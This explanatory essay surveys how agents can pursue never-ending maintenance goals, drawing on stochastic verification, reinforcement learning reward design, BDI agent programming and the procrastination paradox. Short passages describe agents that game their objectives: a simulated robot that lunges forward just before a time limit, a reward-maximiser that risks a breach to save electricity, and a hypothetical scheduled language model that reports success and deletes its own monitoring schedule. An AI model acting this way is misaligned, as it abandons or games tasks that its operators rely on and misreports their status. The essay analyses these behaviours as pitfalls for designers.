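A particular run may fail much earlier than the expected time. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (conference paper; journal version 2012), instead bound the probability that a system fails before a given time. They consider systems with Gaussian noise, which can be arbitrarily large. If such a system is stable only near its target, a disturbance will eventually push it out of the stable region with probability one, so a worst-case analysis cannot guarantee that it stays safe. According to *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025), most methods for systems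 with random disturbances now aim for a high probability of safety over a finite time.

Steinhardt and Tedrake look for a function B that gives each state a non-negative score. It must be at least B₀ everywhere outside the permitted region, and inside the region its expected value may rise by at most c per step. Then

probability of leaving within T steps ≤ (B(starting state) + cT)/B₀

If we stop the system as soon as it leaves, its expected score after T steps is at most B(starting state) + cT. Every run that has left has a score of at least B₀, so if too many had left, the expected score would exceed this limit.

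Suppose that, for the store room, B starts at 1, c is 0.001 per minute, and B₀ is 1,000. The chance of a warm reading within 30 days is then at most 4.4%. After about 1.9 years, the bound exceeds 100% and gives the manager no information.

One of their examples is a controller that balances a pendulum upright, taking 100 time steps a second. They prove that the chance that the pendulum tilts by more than 30° within an hour, or 360,000 steps, is below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large range of starting positions. Their estimate from a linear approximation is far lower, at about 1 in 10 billion for the best starting positions. But they argue that a designer usually wants to know where the system works with, say, 99% probability, and the two methods largely agree on that.

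The results for the rimless wheel are less encouraging. An exact treatment of the random slope guarantees only that the wheel has at least an even chance of lasting about 50 steps. A Gaussian approximation to the slope's effect on the wheel raises this to 12,647 steps, but the guarantee then applies to the approximation. If the wheel had the nearly constant chance of failing at each step that Byl and Tedrake computed, it would have an even chance of lasting about 446,000 steps.

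If c were zero, the bound would not grow with T and would cover an endless run. Steinhardt and Tedrake explain that, for smooth enough dynamics, no function allows c = 0 unless the noise vanishes near the target. The pendulum gets small random pushes even when it is upright, so their guarantee can cover an hour but not an endless run.

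## Can rewards express the goal, and can an agent learn it?

Steinhardt and Tedrake had equations for their pendulum, but a reinforcement learning agent often starts without a model of its surroundings. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns a policy that maximizes some total of those rewards. A designer who wants p kept true must decide which steps earn a reward and how to add the rewards up. Both decisions affect which policy maximizes the total.

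### One choice, five objectives

The designer could give one unit of reward for each step until p first fails, or a penalty of one unit when it first fails. She could then add these up over a fixed number of steps, take their long-run average, or discount them before adding them up. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so even an endless stream of equal rewards has a finite total.

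Consider the cellar from the previous section again, but with a worse store room:

- Option A is to move the stock to the cellar. There is a 10% chance that it gets warm on the way, and no risk afterwards.
- Option B is to leave the stock in the store room, where each day there is a 1% chance that it gets warm.

| Objective | Score of A | Score of B | A is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that p holds for T days | 0.9 | 0.99^T | T is at least 11 |
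| One unit per day until the first breach, over T days | 0.9T | 99(1 − 0.99^T) | T is at least 21 |
| One unit per day until the first breach, discounted | 0.9/(1 − γ) | 0.99/(1 − 0.99γ) | γ is above 10/11 |
| Minus one at the first breach, discounted | −0.1 | −0.01/(1 − 0.99γ) | γ is above 10/11 |
| One unit per day until the first breach, long-run average | 0.9 | 0 | Always |

B has a 90.4% chance of lasting ten days and an 89.5% chance of lasting eleven, so a reward for surviving to day T favours B up to T = 10 and A after that. A daily reward favours B up to T = 20, because it also counts the cold days before a failure, and B's failures can come late, while all of A's come on the first day. For a goal of 15 days, the survival reward therefore favours A and the daily reward favours B.

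Anything that raises one of the two discounted objectives on average also raises the other. If the first breach comes on day n, the daily rewards add up to (1 − γ^(n−1))/(1 − γ) and the penalty is −γ^(n−1).

In the penalty version, discounting works like a deadline on a random date. Suppose that after each day the run ends with probability 1 − γ. The chance that it is still going on day n is γ^(n−1), so the discounted penalty is minus the chance that a breach comes before the run ends. The deadline is on average 1/(1 − γ) days away, which is 11 days at γ = 10/11 and 100 days at γ = 0.99. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses the same device in a proof, replacing a lower discount factor with a chance of moving to a state that never yields a reward.

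An agent with γ = 0.9 leaves the stock in the store room. It faces the same choice every morning, so it keeps leaving the stock there until the stock gets warm. The length of a step also matters. If the agent acts once a minute, γ = 0.99 puts the average deadline less than two hours away, and a breach at this time tomorrow counts about half a millionth as much as a breach now.

The long-run average favours A because the rewards stop permanently at the first breach. If cold days after a breach also earned a unit, the average would equal the availability described earlier, which a single breach doesn't lower.

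Another problem with penalties is that an agent may risk a breach to earn reward for something else. Suppose the penalty for a breach is 1,000 units, and switching the compressor off for a minute earns 0.1 units for saving electricity but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach. The added risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.01 units, so the agent switches the compressor off. A larger penalty would prevent this, but with any finite penalty the agent would still take a small enough risk.

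### What agents do near the time limit

Designers usually train agents in short episodes, resetting the simulator after a fixed number of steps so that the agent sees varied situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two cases. In the first, the time limit is part of the task, so the agent should know how much time is left. In the second, the task is meant to continue and the limit is there only to help training. They tested both cases on small puzzles and on simulated robots trained with PPO, a common algorithm.

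One of the puzzles has two states, a safe state and a trap that the agent can't leave. The agent starts in the safe state, where it can stay for no reward or jump into the trap for a reward of +1. Every step in the trap then gives a reward of −1. If the episode lasts T steps, the best policy is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent that receives the remaining time can learn this policy, but an agent that doesn't can do no better than always staying. If p means "not in the trap", the agent that learns the best policy keeps p true until the last step, when it can jump without a penalty because the episode ends.

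Something similar happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. They note that this policy is no use if the robot is meant to keep moving indefinitely, though it does well on the objective they gave it. An agent trained without the remaining time and without discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus for each step it stayed up.

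A task with a time limit is still finite when the agent can't observe the limit. Suppose a robot earns one unit of reward for each step it balances a pole. If the pole is upright early in the episode, the robot can still earn many units, but near the limit it can earn only a few from the same position. An agent that can't tell these situations apart learns an average of their values. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment with a simulated pendulum, an agent that knew the time learned an accurate value estimate that fell over time, while an agent that didn't know it learned a constant estimate.

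Their correction for continuing tasks concerns how the agent estimates the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward it can expect from there. After each step, many algorithms move the old estimate towards a target:

reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

If the pole has fallen, no more rewards will come, so the target is the reward alone. A common mistake is using the reward alone at a time-out too. With γ = 0.99, a pole that stays up forever has a value of 100, but the mistaken target for an upright pole at the time-out is 1, as if it had just fallen. Using the full formula at time-outs corrects this, giving 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The simulator still resets, but the estimate now includes the rewards that would have followed.

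With this change, Hopper trained on episodes of 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The corrected PPO did much better than standard PPO on both Hopper and a two-legged walker.

The estimated value at the cut serves the same purpose as the condition on the last state in the planning examples. If the generator's tank is nearly empty when the episode ends, an accurate estimate is low, so the agent has a reason to save fuel. But the agent has to learn this estimate, and Pardo and colleagues warn that their method needs reliable predictions. The agent won't have these for states it has hardly visited. Their corrected agents also still discounted rewards (γ = 0.99), so the million steps are evidence of how one policy behaved in a simulator and don't show that the objective was □p.

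*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the time limit can strongly affect how well agents learn to reach a target, and suggests tuning it. For a maintenance goal, tuning the limit seems safe only with the correction in place, because otherwise changing the limit also changes the goal.

### No discount factor is close enough to one

Perhaps the designer could simply choose a γ very close to 1. In the cellar example, anything above 10/11 gives the choice that □p requires. But if the store room's daily risk is h instead of 1%, the agent chooses the cellar only when

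γ > (0.1 − h)/(0.1 × (1 − h))

If the daily risk h is 0.01%, γ must be above 0.9991 for the agent to choose the cellar, and this threshold tends to 1 as h shrinks. Yet under □p the cellar is better for every h above zero, because stock in the store room would eventually get warm with probability one. The store room is better only if h is zero. So a designer who doesn't know h can't choose γ correctly.

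As γ approaches 1, learning also slows down and most algorithms become less stable, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

More elaborate rewards would not solve the problem. Alur and colleagues consider reward machines, which can give different rewards for the same step depending on what has happened before. They prove that in some environments, whatever reward machine and discount factor γ the designer picks, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest discounted reward doesn't have the highest chance of satisfying the goal. They give the full proof for ◇p and say that a small change makes it work for □p.

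Suppose some choice of rewards and γ always gave a higher score to whichever option was more likely to satisfy □p. If the store room had no risk at all, B would keep p true forever with probability one, so B would have to score higher than A by some margin. Now suppose the store room has a tiny daily risk. Discounting makes all rewards after some date too small to close the margin, and if the risk is small enough, p will almost certainly still hold at that date. B therefore still scores higher, even though its chance of satisfying □p has dropped from 1 to 0 while A's is still 0.9.

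### Averages that remember

Long-run average rewards can express □p. Alur and colleagues give a reward machine that needs to remember only whether p has ever failed, and that pays 1 per step before the first breach and 0 after it. The average is then 1 on a trace that satisfies □p and 0 on any other, so its expected value is exactly the probability of □p. (It therefore also gives every policy the same score when failure is certain in the long run.)

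The memory is essential, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current step, a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere for ever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single step, like a single warm reading, has no effect on an endless average.

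For □◇p, one bit of memory isn't enough. A room could be cold infinitely often but so rarely that its average reward is almost the same as if it were never cold. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine works in every environment if its only input is whether p is true at each step. They leave open whether a designer who knows an environment's states and actions, but not its probabilities, could build one that works there.

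Le and colleagues show that average rewards can express every LTL formula, and the somewhat larger class of "ω-regular" goals, which a finite automaton reading infinite traces can check. Their reward machine records every transition the agent has seen and uses this record to identify loops of behaviour that would satisfy the goal if repeated for ever. Once in such a loop, the agent earns 1 per step while it follows the prescribed actions. If it departs from them, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition. For □◇p, the loop might be "run the compressor when the room is warm, and switch it off when the room is cold". The agent then earns an average of 1 for keeping to the loop, however few of the readings in it are cold.

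The drawback is that the machine's memory grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions. A much smaller machine is enough if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are.

### Two store rooms that produce the same data

A reward that expresses the goal correctly is useful only if the agent can learn to maximise it. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ the designer chooses, the agent must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ, the goal, and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

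Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal meets this standard if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always decided whether a trace satisfies the goal. "Cold for the next 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but □p, ◇p and □◇p are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety goals such as □p.

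To see why, suppose the store room has two compressors and the agent can run either one. In one world, the left compressor never fails, and the right one has a one-in-a-million chance of failing for good each minute. In the other world, the reverse is true. A policy of always running the left compressor satisfies □p with probability one in the first world and zero in the second.

Suppose the agent tries each compressor for 30 days. In either world, there is about a 96% chance that neither fails, in which case the agent has the same data in both worlds and has to guess which one it is in. Alternating between the compressors would not help, since the unreliable one would eventually fail in either world.

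The guess matters much less for a goal that ends. If the manager needs the room cold for only another 30 days, choosing the wrong compressor reduces the chance of success from 100% to about 96%. A recurring risk of failure that is too small to show up in a trial is also too small to do much harm over a similar period, but it makes failure certain over an endless run.

Yang and colleagues use a similar pair of worlds, in which each action has a probability p_leak of leading to a permanently good state or a permanently bad one, and otherwise nothing changes. They show that the agent needs at least

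N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p_leak)

samples. For 95% confidence, that is about 2,300 samples if p_leak is 0.001, and 2.3 million if it is one in a million. At one sample a minute, 2.3 million samples take over four years. Since p_leak can be as small as we like, no fixed number of samples is enough for every world.

They also tested existing learning algorithms on these worlds, where the goal was to eventually reach the good state. As they lowered the probability from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find a good policy reliably. A user who doesn't know the probability can't tell how long to train.

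Discounted rewards do have PAC algorithms, because small errors in the estimated probabilities make only a small difference to a policy's discounted value. Alur and colleagues call this property robustness, and □p lacks it, as the two compressors show. The designer therefore has to choose between an objective that means "for ever" and one that an agent can reliably learn from a finite trial, because the first has to be sensitive to even a tiny chance of failure, and that sensitivity prevents reliable learning.

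An agent can still learn □p in a weaker sense. Le and colleagues give an algorithm for average rewards that works in rounds. Round k solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, so the average deadline is k steps away, and the required accuracy rises each round. The chance that round k fails is at most 1/k². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. With their reward machine, this extends to all LTL goals. But the data don't reveal when that round has been reached, so anyone who stops training has no guarantee about the resulting policy.

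### What a deployed agent would have to know

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to recover a guarantee. One is to use a goal with a fixed end. The store-room agent can always do this, but "cold throughout March" has the problems described earlier. Another is to change what "always" means, as in a discounted variant of LTL that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017. A third is to have the algorithm report the best ε it has reached, though it may be ε = 1, in which case the manager learns nothing.

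The remaining approaches keep □p and assume more about the environment. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues gave an algorithm whose guarantee requires the user to supply a minimum for all nonzero transition probabilities. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001, an agent that tries the action 6,900 times in the same state has at most a 0.1% chance of missing any particular outcome. This assumption could suit a board game with dice. For a compressor, it would mean that any possible failure happens on average within 17 hours of running. A more realistic minimum of one in a million raises the number of trials to 6.9 million, which would take 13 years for a single action in a single state.

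Fu and Topcu, also in 2014, instead assumed that the user knows how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. A user who has watched only a few months of operation is unlikely to know this if the important failures happen once in ten years.

In most of these results, the agent can also restart after a failure. In a real store room, the agent finds out that a compressor is unreliable by letting the stock get warm, and by then □p is permanently false. Training in a simulator avoids this damage, but the simulator contains only the failures its designers thought of, with the probabilities they assigned.

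In a March 2026 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Kazemi and colleagues have their agent learn over a single lifetime without resets. They assume that the environment is "communicating", which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state. They also restrict the goals to what they call absolute liveness. If a trace satisfies such a goal, it still does after we add any finite sequence of states to its start. Both ◇□p and □◇p qualify, but □p doesn't, because adding one warm reading at the start violates it.

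Kazemi and colleagues' reward scheme for ◇□p works roughly like this: at some point, the agent declares that the room will be cold from then on. It earns one unit for each cold reading after that, but if the room gets warm, it receives a penalty and has to start again. A finite number of false declarations doesn't change the long-run average reward, so the agent can make mistakes for as long as it needs to. They prove that a standard average-reward algorithm then converges to a policy with the best possible chance of satisfying the goal, if the penalty is large enough. How large it must be depends on the unknown probabilities. They report that in experiments the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

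An inbox probably comes close to meeting the assumption that the agent can return to earlier states, because the agent can clear a backlog. A store room might too, if someone repairs compressors and replaces spoiled stock. A reactor that has melted down can't return to its earlier states, so the result doesn't cover it. The result also doesn't help a manager who can't tolerate any failures while the agent learns.

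Several of these models also assume that the agent can observe the full state and that the transition probabilities never change. A thermometer doesn't show that a bearing is wearing out, so two situations that look the same to the agent may carry very different risks. The risk on the compressor's first day is also a poor guide to the risk in its tenth year.

An engineer can sometimes establish without any trials whether a risk is zero or one in a million, the distinction on which □p depends. She may know, for example, that a deep cellar has no source of heat that could warm it to 5 °C. With enough such facts, she could work out an invariant set by the earlier methods and allow the agent only actions that keep the system inside that set. The agent could then learn by trial and error to use less electricity, while the guarantee about the temperature came from her model.

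## How does an agent program act on a goal that never completes?

An agent's programmer has to decide when the agent should act on a goal and when it should delete the goal. Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which the agent stores explicit lists of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. A "belief" here is a stored entry, such as "the room is cold". On each cycle, the program updates the beliefs, checks the goals against them, and carries out the next step of a plan.

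An agent can delete an achievement goal once it believes the goal is achieved. A goal like "keep the room below 5 °C" is never completed, so the program needs other rules for how long to keep the goal and how to act on it while it does.

### When may the agent give the goal up?

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), an agent has a persistent goal φ if it believes φ is false now, has chosen that φ be true later, and will not give up that choice until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes such an agent as fanatically committed.

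This definition suits cooling the room, but not keeping it cold. An agent whose room is already cold can't have a persistent goal that the room be cold, because it would have to believe that the room is warm. If the goal is □p instead, the agent would have to choose a future in which the room gets warm at least once and then stays cold forever, because "later" means false now and true at some later time.

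If we ignore the requirement that φ start out false and keep only the rules for dropping φ, the agent may drop □p once it believes □p is true. No log can justify that belief, but a proof can, such as the earlier one for the agent that runs the compressor at 4 °C and above. That proof assumes the agent keeps running the compressor, however, so it no longer applies if the agent drops the goal. Believing □p is true is therefore a safe reason to stop only if the room would stay cold without the agent, as a deep cellar might.

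If we take □p literally, an agent shouldn't stop just because the goal has become impossible. After one warm reading, nothing can make the original □p true, so the agent may abandon the room at 5.1 °C, when a few minutes of cooling might still save the stock. To avoid this, the program can check at each step whether the agent can keep the room cold from some later point on. The goal is then impossible only if, say, the compressor has broken and nobody will ever repair it.

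Cohen and Levesque also let an agent hold a goal for a reason and drop it when the reason no longer applies. This leaves four ways for an indefinite maintenance goal to end:

- **Impossibility:** the agent believes that it can no longer keep or restore the condition.
- **Loss of the reason:** the manager has sold the stock, so nobody needs a cold room.
- **A stated end:** the goal was to keep the room cold until the lorry came, and it has come.
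- **Withdrawal:** the manager tells the agent to stop.

A mistaken belief can trigger any of these too early. Impossibility and loss of the reason seem the riskiest because the agent has to judge them for itself, whereas the manager can choose an end condition that is easy to check, such as a signed delivery note.

Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues an achievement goal forever. That assumption would be wrong for "keep the room cold", since an agent that never drops this goal is doing what the manager asked.

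### Repairing a breach or preventing it

In *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013) write a maintenance goal as maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F), which has six parts. One of their examples is a Mars rover that must keep its battery charged.

| Part | What it specifies | Value for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| κ | When the goal applies | The rover is online |
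| C | The condition to keep true | Charge is at least 10% |
| R | What to achieve after a breach | Charge of at least 30% |
| P | What to achieve when the agent predicts a breach | Charge of at least 60% |
| S | When the goal has succeeded | False |
| F | When the goal has failed | The battery has failed |

Setting S to "false" means that the goal never completes. The rover then keeps the goal until its battery fails or it drops the goal for some other reason.

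The two responses, R and P, come from *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006). In reactive maintenance, the agent adopts R once it believes that C is false (¬C). In proactive maintenance, it adopts P when it believes that C is still true but a prediction procedure, π, indicates that C will become false, written π(¬C). According to Harland and colleagues, most earlier work covered only the reactive case.

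An agent that only reacts can't guarantee □C, because it does nothing until C is false. If each repair takes at most k steps, the agent can guarantee □◇≤k C, the earlier requirement that limits how long C may stay false.

But the same rule can be reactive for one condition and proactive for another. The rover's 10% threshold is above the critically low level, so correcting a drop below 10% also prevents a flat battery. Similarly, an agent that starts the compressor at 4 °C reacts to a breach of "below 4 °C" and prevents a breach of "below 5 °C". The agent doesn't need to predict anything while running, but its designer has to know how fast the room can warm up.

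Harland and colleagues don't specify how far ahead π looks. As the generator example showed, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead can enter a state from which failure is certain.

They also mention a possible variant in which the agent tries R if P fails, and drops the maintenance goal only if R fails too. Even then, it may be too soon to drop a goal meant to last indefinitely. For example, a rover that can't recharge in a dust storm may be able to recharge the next day.

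### Actions that the goal rules out

A maintenance goal should sometimes stop an agent from taking an action. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2008), in *Satisfying Maintenance Goals*, argue that rules for starting repairs aren't enough, because an agent may violate a maintenance goal while pursuing another goal. Their agent therefore looks ahead at possible sequences of actions and avoids those that would cause a violation.

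In their example, a truck must carry parcels from a to b without running out of fuel. The route has two stops, ab1 and ab2, with a gas station at ab1. Each of the three legs uses one unit of fuel. The truck starts with two units, so it reaches ab1 with one. If it drives on without refueling, it will reach ab2 with an empty tank. An agent that looks ahead rules out driving on and fills the tank to three units, so the truck reaches b with one unit left. A rule that reacted only to an empty tank would first apply at ab2, where there is no fuel to buy.

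Suppose instead that the truck starts with three units of fuel and the agent looks only one step ahead. At ab1 the truck has two units, and driving on would leave one, so the agent may skip the gas station. At ab2, the last leg would empty the tank, so the agent does not drive it. The truck stays at ab2 with one unit left, and the agent never violates its maintenance goal but also never delivers the parcels.

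Looking further ahead doesn't help if the goals really conflict. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk add a weight limit to the truck, which can make only one trip, and suppose that the parcels together exceed the limit. They consider three ways to handle this:

- The agent refuses to deliver anything. This makes sense if the truck won't start when overloaded and the parcels are parts of a closet, which are useless unless all of them arrive.
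- The agent overloads the truck, but only if there is no other way to deliver the parcels, and unloads it as soon as it arrives.
- The agent weakens its achievement goal and takes only some of the parcels, based on their weight and importance.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk treat maintenance goals as hard constraints and weaken the achievement goal instead. They think this is usually appropriate for limits on resources or time that the agent can't easily lift. Brief violations make more sense on the continuous-satisfaction reading than on the infinitary one, because on the infinitary reading the agent gains nothing by ending a lapse quickly.

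### From a formula to a running goal

A goal to keep something true often has a condition for when to start or stop. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, let the programmer write such goals as LTL formulas. One of their examples is an assistant that must schedule a meeting and then keep the participants available until it takes place. They give five patterns for keeping a condition p true, where τ and τ′ are events or conditions that mark the start or end.

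| When p must hold | Formula | Store-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | □p | Keep the room cold from now on |
| Until τ | p U τ | Keep it cold until the lorry comes |
| After τ | ◇(τ ∧ □p) | At some delivery, start keeping it cold for good |
| Once, between τ and τ′ | ◇(τ ∧ (p U τ′)) | Keep it cold from some delivery until a collection |
| Every time, from τ to τ′ | □(τ → (p U τ′)) | After every delivery, keep it cold until a collection |

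The program translates its goals into two basic kinds. A(p) means "achieve p", and M(p, τ) means "maintain p until τ". Dastani and colleagues write a goal with no end as M(p, ⊥), where ⊥ is always false. The agent deletes M(p, τ) when it believes τ, so it never deletes M(p, ⊥).

(In LTL, p U ⊥ is false on every trace, so Dastani and colleagues define M(p, ⊥) separately as maintaining p forever.)

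If the manager gives the agent the goal □p, the program does the following:

1. It adds □p to the list of goals but suspends it. If the agent believes that the room is warm, it also adopts A(p), the goal of cooling it.
2. Once the agent believes that the room is cold, the program activates □p.
3. It then deletes □p and adopts M(p, ⊥) in its place.

The "after τ" pattern can be dangerous because the agent may try to bring about τ. The pattern's formula is false unless τ happens, so if the agent doesn't believe both τ and p, it adopts a goal to achieve both. Suppose τ is "the fire alarm has sounded" and p is "the exits are unlocked". The agent would then try to make the alarm sound. A programmer who wants the exits unlocked only if there is an alarm should use the "every time" pattern, for example with "the fire brigade gives the all-clear" as τ′. Under that pattern, the agent doesn't try to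 bring about τ, but it can't succeed if the alarm sounds while the exits are locked, so they would have to be unlocked before any alarm. Dastani and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that p is true whenever τ is.

The paper proves that its translations are correct if the basic goals work. For M(p, ⊥), this assumption is that the agent will believe p at every later step while the goal is active. The proof for □p is very short because the assumption covers everything after the current step. The paper defends the assumption by pointing to methods that use lookahead, which has the limits described earlier. Its contribution is a way to build complicated maintenance goals out of a simple one that already works.

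The assumption also affects what happens after a lapse. If the agent comes to believe that the room is warm, the general rules suspend M(p, ⊥) and reactivate it once the agent believes that the room is cold again. But none of these rules adopts A(p) while M(p, ⊥) is suspended, and the program has already deleted □p. Unless the programmer adds a repair rule, the agent may wait for the room to get cold.

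Even if the assumption holds, the proof covers only the agent's beliefs. Dastani and colleagues check each formula against the sequence of the agent's beliefs, so an agent whose thermometer is stuck at 3 °C satisfies □p even if the room is at 12 °C.

The program treats anything that isn't in the belief list as false. If the thermometer breaks and the program removes its last reading, the agent violates "always cold" but not "never warm", as with the ended state earlier. For a store room, it would be safer to count a missing reading as a possible breach.

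### A goal that spends most of its time waiting

Harland and colleagues also describe the states a goal passes through in an agent program. A new goal is *pending* until the agent decides to act on it. An achievement goal then becomes *active*, and the agent looks for a plan. A maintenance goal instead moves to *monitoring*, where the agent checks the condition but has no plan to carry out. The goal becomes active only when the agent detects or predicts a breach, and it returns to monitoring once the recovery or preventive goal succeeds.

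If all goes well, a maintenance goal may never lead the agent to do anything, so a working goal is easy to confuse with a suspended one. In this scheme, a suspended goal stays on the agent's list, but the agent doesn't respond to a breach. A manager who finds "keep the room cold" on the list should therefore also check that the goal's state is "monitoring" or "active".

The program applies changes to its goals before it continues its plans. If the rover's charge falls below 10% halfway through an experiment, the program changes the state of the battery goal before it carries out the next step. The designer can also add a rule that suspends the experiment until the battery has recovered.

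An agent can end a goal by dropping it, which means stopping at once, or by aborting it, which means carrying out clean-up actions first. For the store room, these actions might include telling the manager that nobody is controlling the temperature any more. Clean-up matters more for an indefinite maintenance goal than for most achievement goals, because other people may go on relying on the condition after the agent stops.

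Progress on such a goal is hard to report. An agent asked to keep a room cold indefinitely never reaches a halfway point, as it would in mid-March if asked to keep the room cold only for that month. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (2015) defines partial completion for maintenance goals in terms of their relevancy and outlines how an agent could estimate it while running.

### Promising to keep something true

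An agent that drops its own goal may let nobody down, but other people have a say in a goal it has promised to pursue. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) studies promises in which one agent, the debtor, commits to another, the creditor, to keep a condition true. In the paper's example, a gardener agrees to keep a homeowner's lawn green until the contract expires.

Like Baral and colleagues, they reject "always green" because it leaves no room for repairs. They use separate conditions for the state he must maintain and for failure:

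- The commitment takes effect when the two sides agree the contract.
- If the lawn stops being green, the gardener must restore it, but he hasn't broken the commitment yet.
- If the lawn dies before he restores it, he has broken the commitment.
- If the contract expires before then, he has fulfilled it.

This allows for repairs without counting every lapse as a failure, but it can be too generous. Under Telang and colleagues' rules, the commitment is fulfilled when the contract expires, even if the lawn is brown that day and has been for months, as long as it isn't dead. The homeowner can tighten the commitment by requiring a green lawn in the condition for ending it and adding a limit on repair time to the failure condition.

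The rules also let the homeowner release the gardener at any time without anyone breaking the commitment. The gardener can cancel freely only before the contract takes effect. After that, cancelling breaks the commitment. If the commitment has no end date, he can then leave without breaking it only if the homeowner releases him, which is the withdrawal exit from the earlier list.

The gardener may also adopt goals to keep his promise, such as inspecting the lawn every week. If he cancels the commitment, he loses that reason for the goal, and Telang and colleagues say that he may reasonably drop it unless it also supports another commitment.

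Telang and colleagues cover only repairs after the condition fails. *Maintenance of social commitments in multiagent systems* also uses a procedure to predict when a condition will fail unless the agent acts.

### A language model on a timer

A language model does nothing between calls, so an agent built on one can maintain something only if another program keeps calling the model. Suppose a scheduler calls the model every ten minutes with the latest temperature and the stored instruction "keep the room below 5 °C". The model can turn the compressor on or off, and the compressor stays that way until the next call.

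Each call gives the model a small achievement goal, which is to check the room, set the compressor, and stop. The model can truthfully report that it has achieved that goal. The maintenance goal lasts only because the note and the schedule last. If the model finds the room cold, reports success and deletes the schedule, it has treated the maintenance goal as an achievement goal.

The schedule also affects which rules are safe. The earlier thermostat proof relied on one reading a minute. With ten minutes between calls and the compressor off, the room can warm by 2 °C. If the model leaves the compressor off at 3.9 °C, the room may reach 5.9 °C before the next call. To keep the room below 5 °C, the model has to turn the compressor on whenever the reading is 3 °C or above.

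Of the six parts used by Harland and colleagues, the note includes only the condition C. It omits what to do after a breach or before a likely one, when the goal counts as failed, and whether it ever ends. The model has to work these out on every call and may reach different answers each time. Without a record of earlier calls, it also can't distinguish a first warm reading from the tenth in a row.

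The manager could write the missing parts into the note: "Turn the compressor on at 3 °C or above. If two readings in a row are 5 °C or higher, call the engineer. Never delete the schedule. Only I can end this task." She could also have an ordinary program check the temperature every minute and call the model only when something needs a decision. That program would do the monitoring without having to interpret the note.

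## Can an agent put the goal off, or hand it on, forever?

Each call to the scheduled language model is in effect a new agent. It inherits the room and the note from the previous agent and leaves them to the next one. If the compressor breaks down, an agent can phone the engineer or leave that to a later agent. If every agent leaves it to a later one, nobody phones, even if each had good reason to think that somebody would.

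### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons like this:

1. If it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway.
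2. If it presses the button then, the button gets pressed. If it has a proof, the proof is correct, so the button still gets pressed.
3. The button therefore gets pressed in both cases, and it is fine to do nothing now.

Every later step is the same, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who keep planning to do a job later. The paradox also applies to a line of separate agents, each of which can leave the button to the next.

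The mistake is in the second step. The agent trusts its successor's proof, but that proof relies on trusting the next successor's proof, and so on, and nothing in the chain shows that anyone presses the button.

The same gap appears in the equivalence between ◇p and "p, or ○◇p". If p is never true, the equivalence requires only that ◇p have the same truth value at every step, whether true or false. By definition ◇p is false in this case, but agents that check their beliefs only against their successors' beliefs can all agree that it is true.

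The paradox also arises without formal proofs. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* rebuilds it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below one. Suppose the probability that this agent or a later one presses were below one. Then the probability of a later press would also be below one, so this agent would have to press, which contradicts the assumption. The oracle must therefore give a later press a probability of one at every step, so no agent has to press.

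### What agents can prove about their successors

Standard mathematical theories don't allow the second step of the agent's reasoning. By Löb's theorem, if a theory can prove "if this statement is provable here, it is true", it can already prove the statement. A theory that could prove this for every statement would therefore prove everything, including contradictions. So an agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't prove in general that a successor using the same theory will act only on true conclusions. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) treats this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, as part of the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

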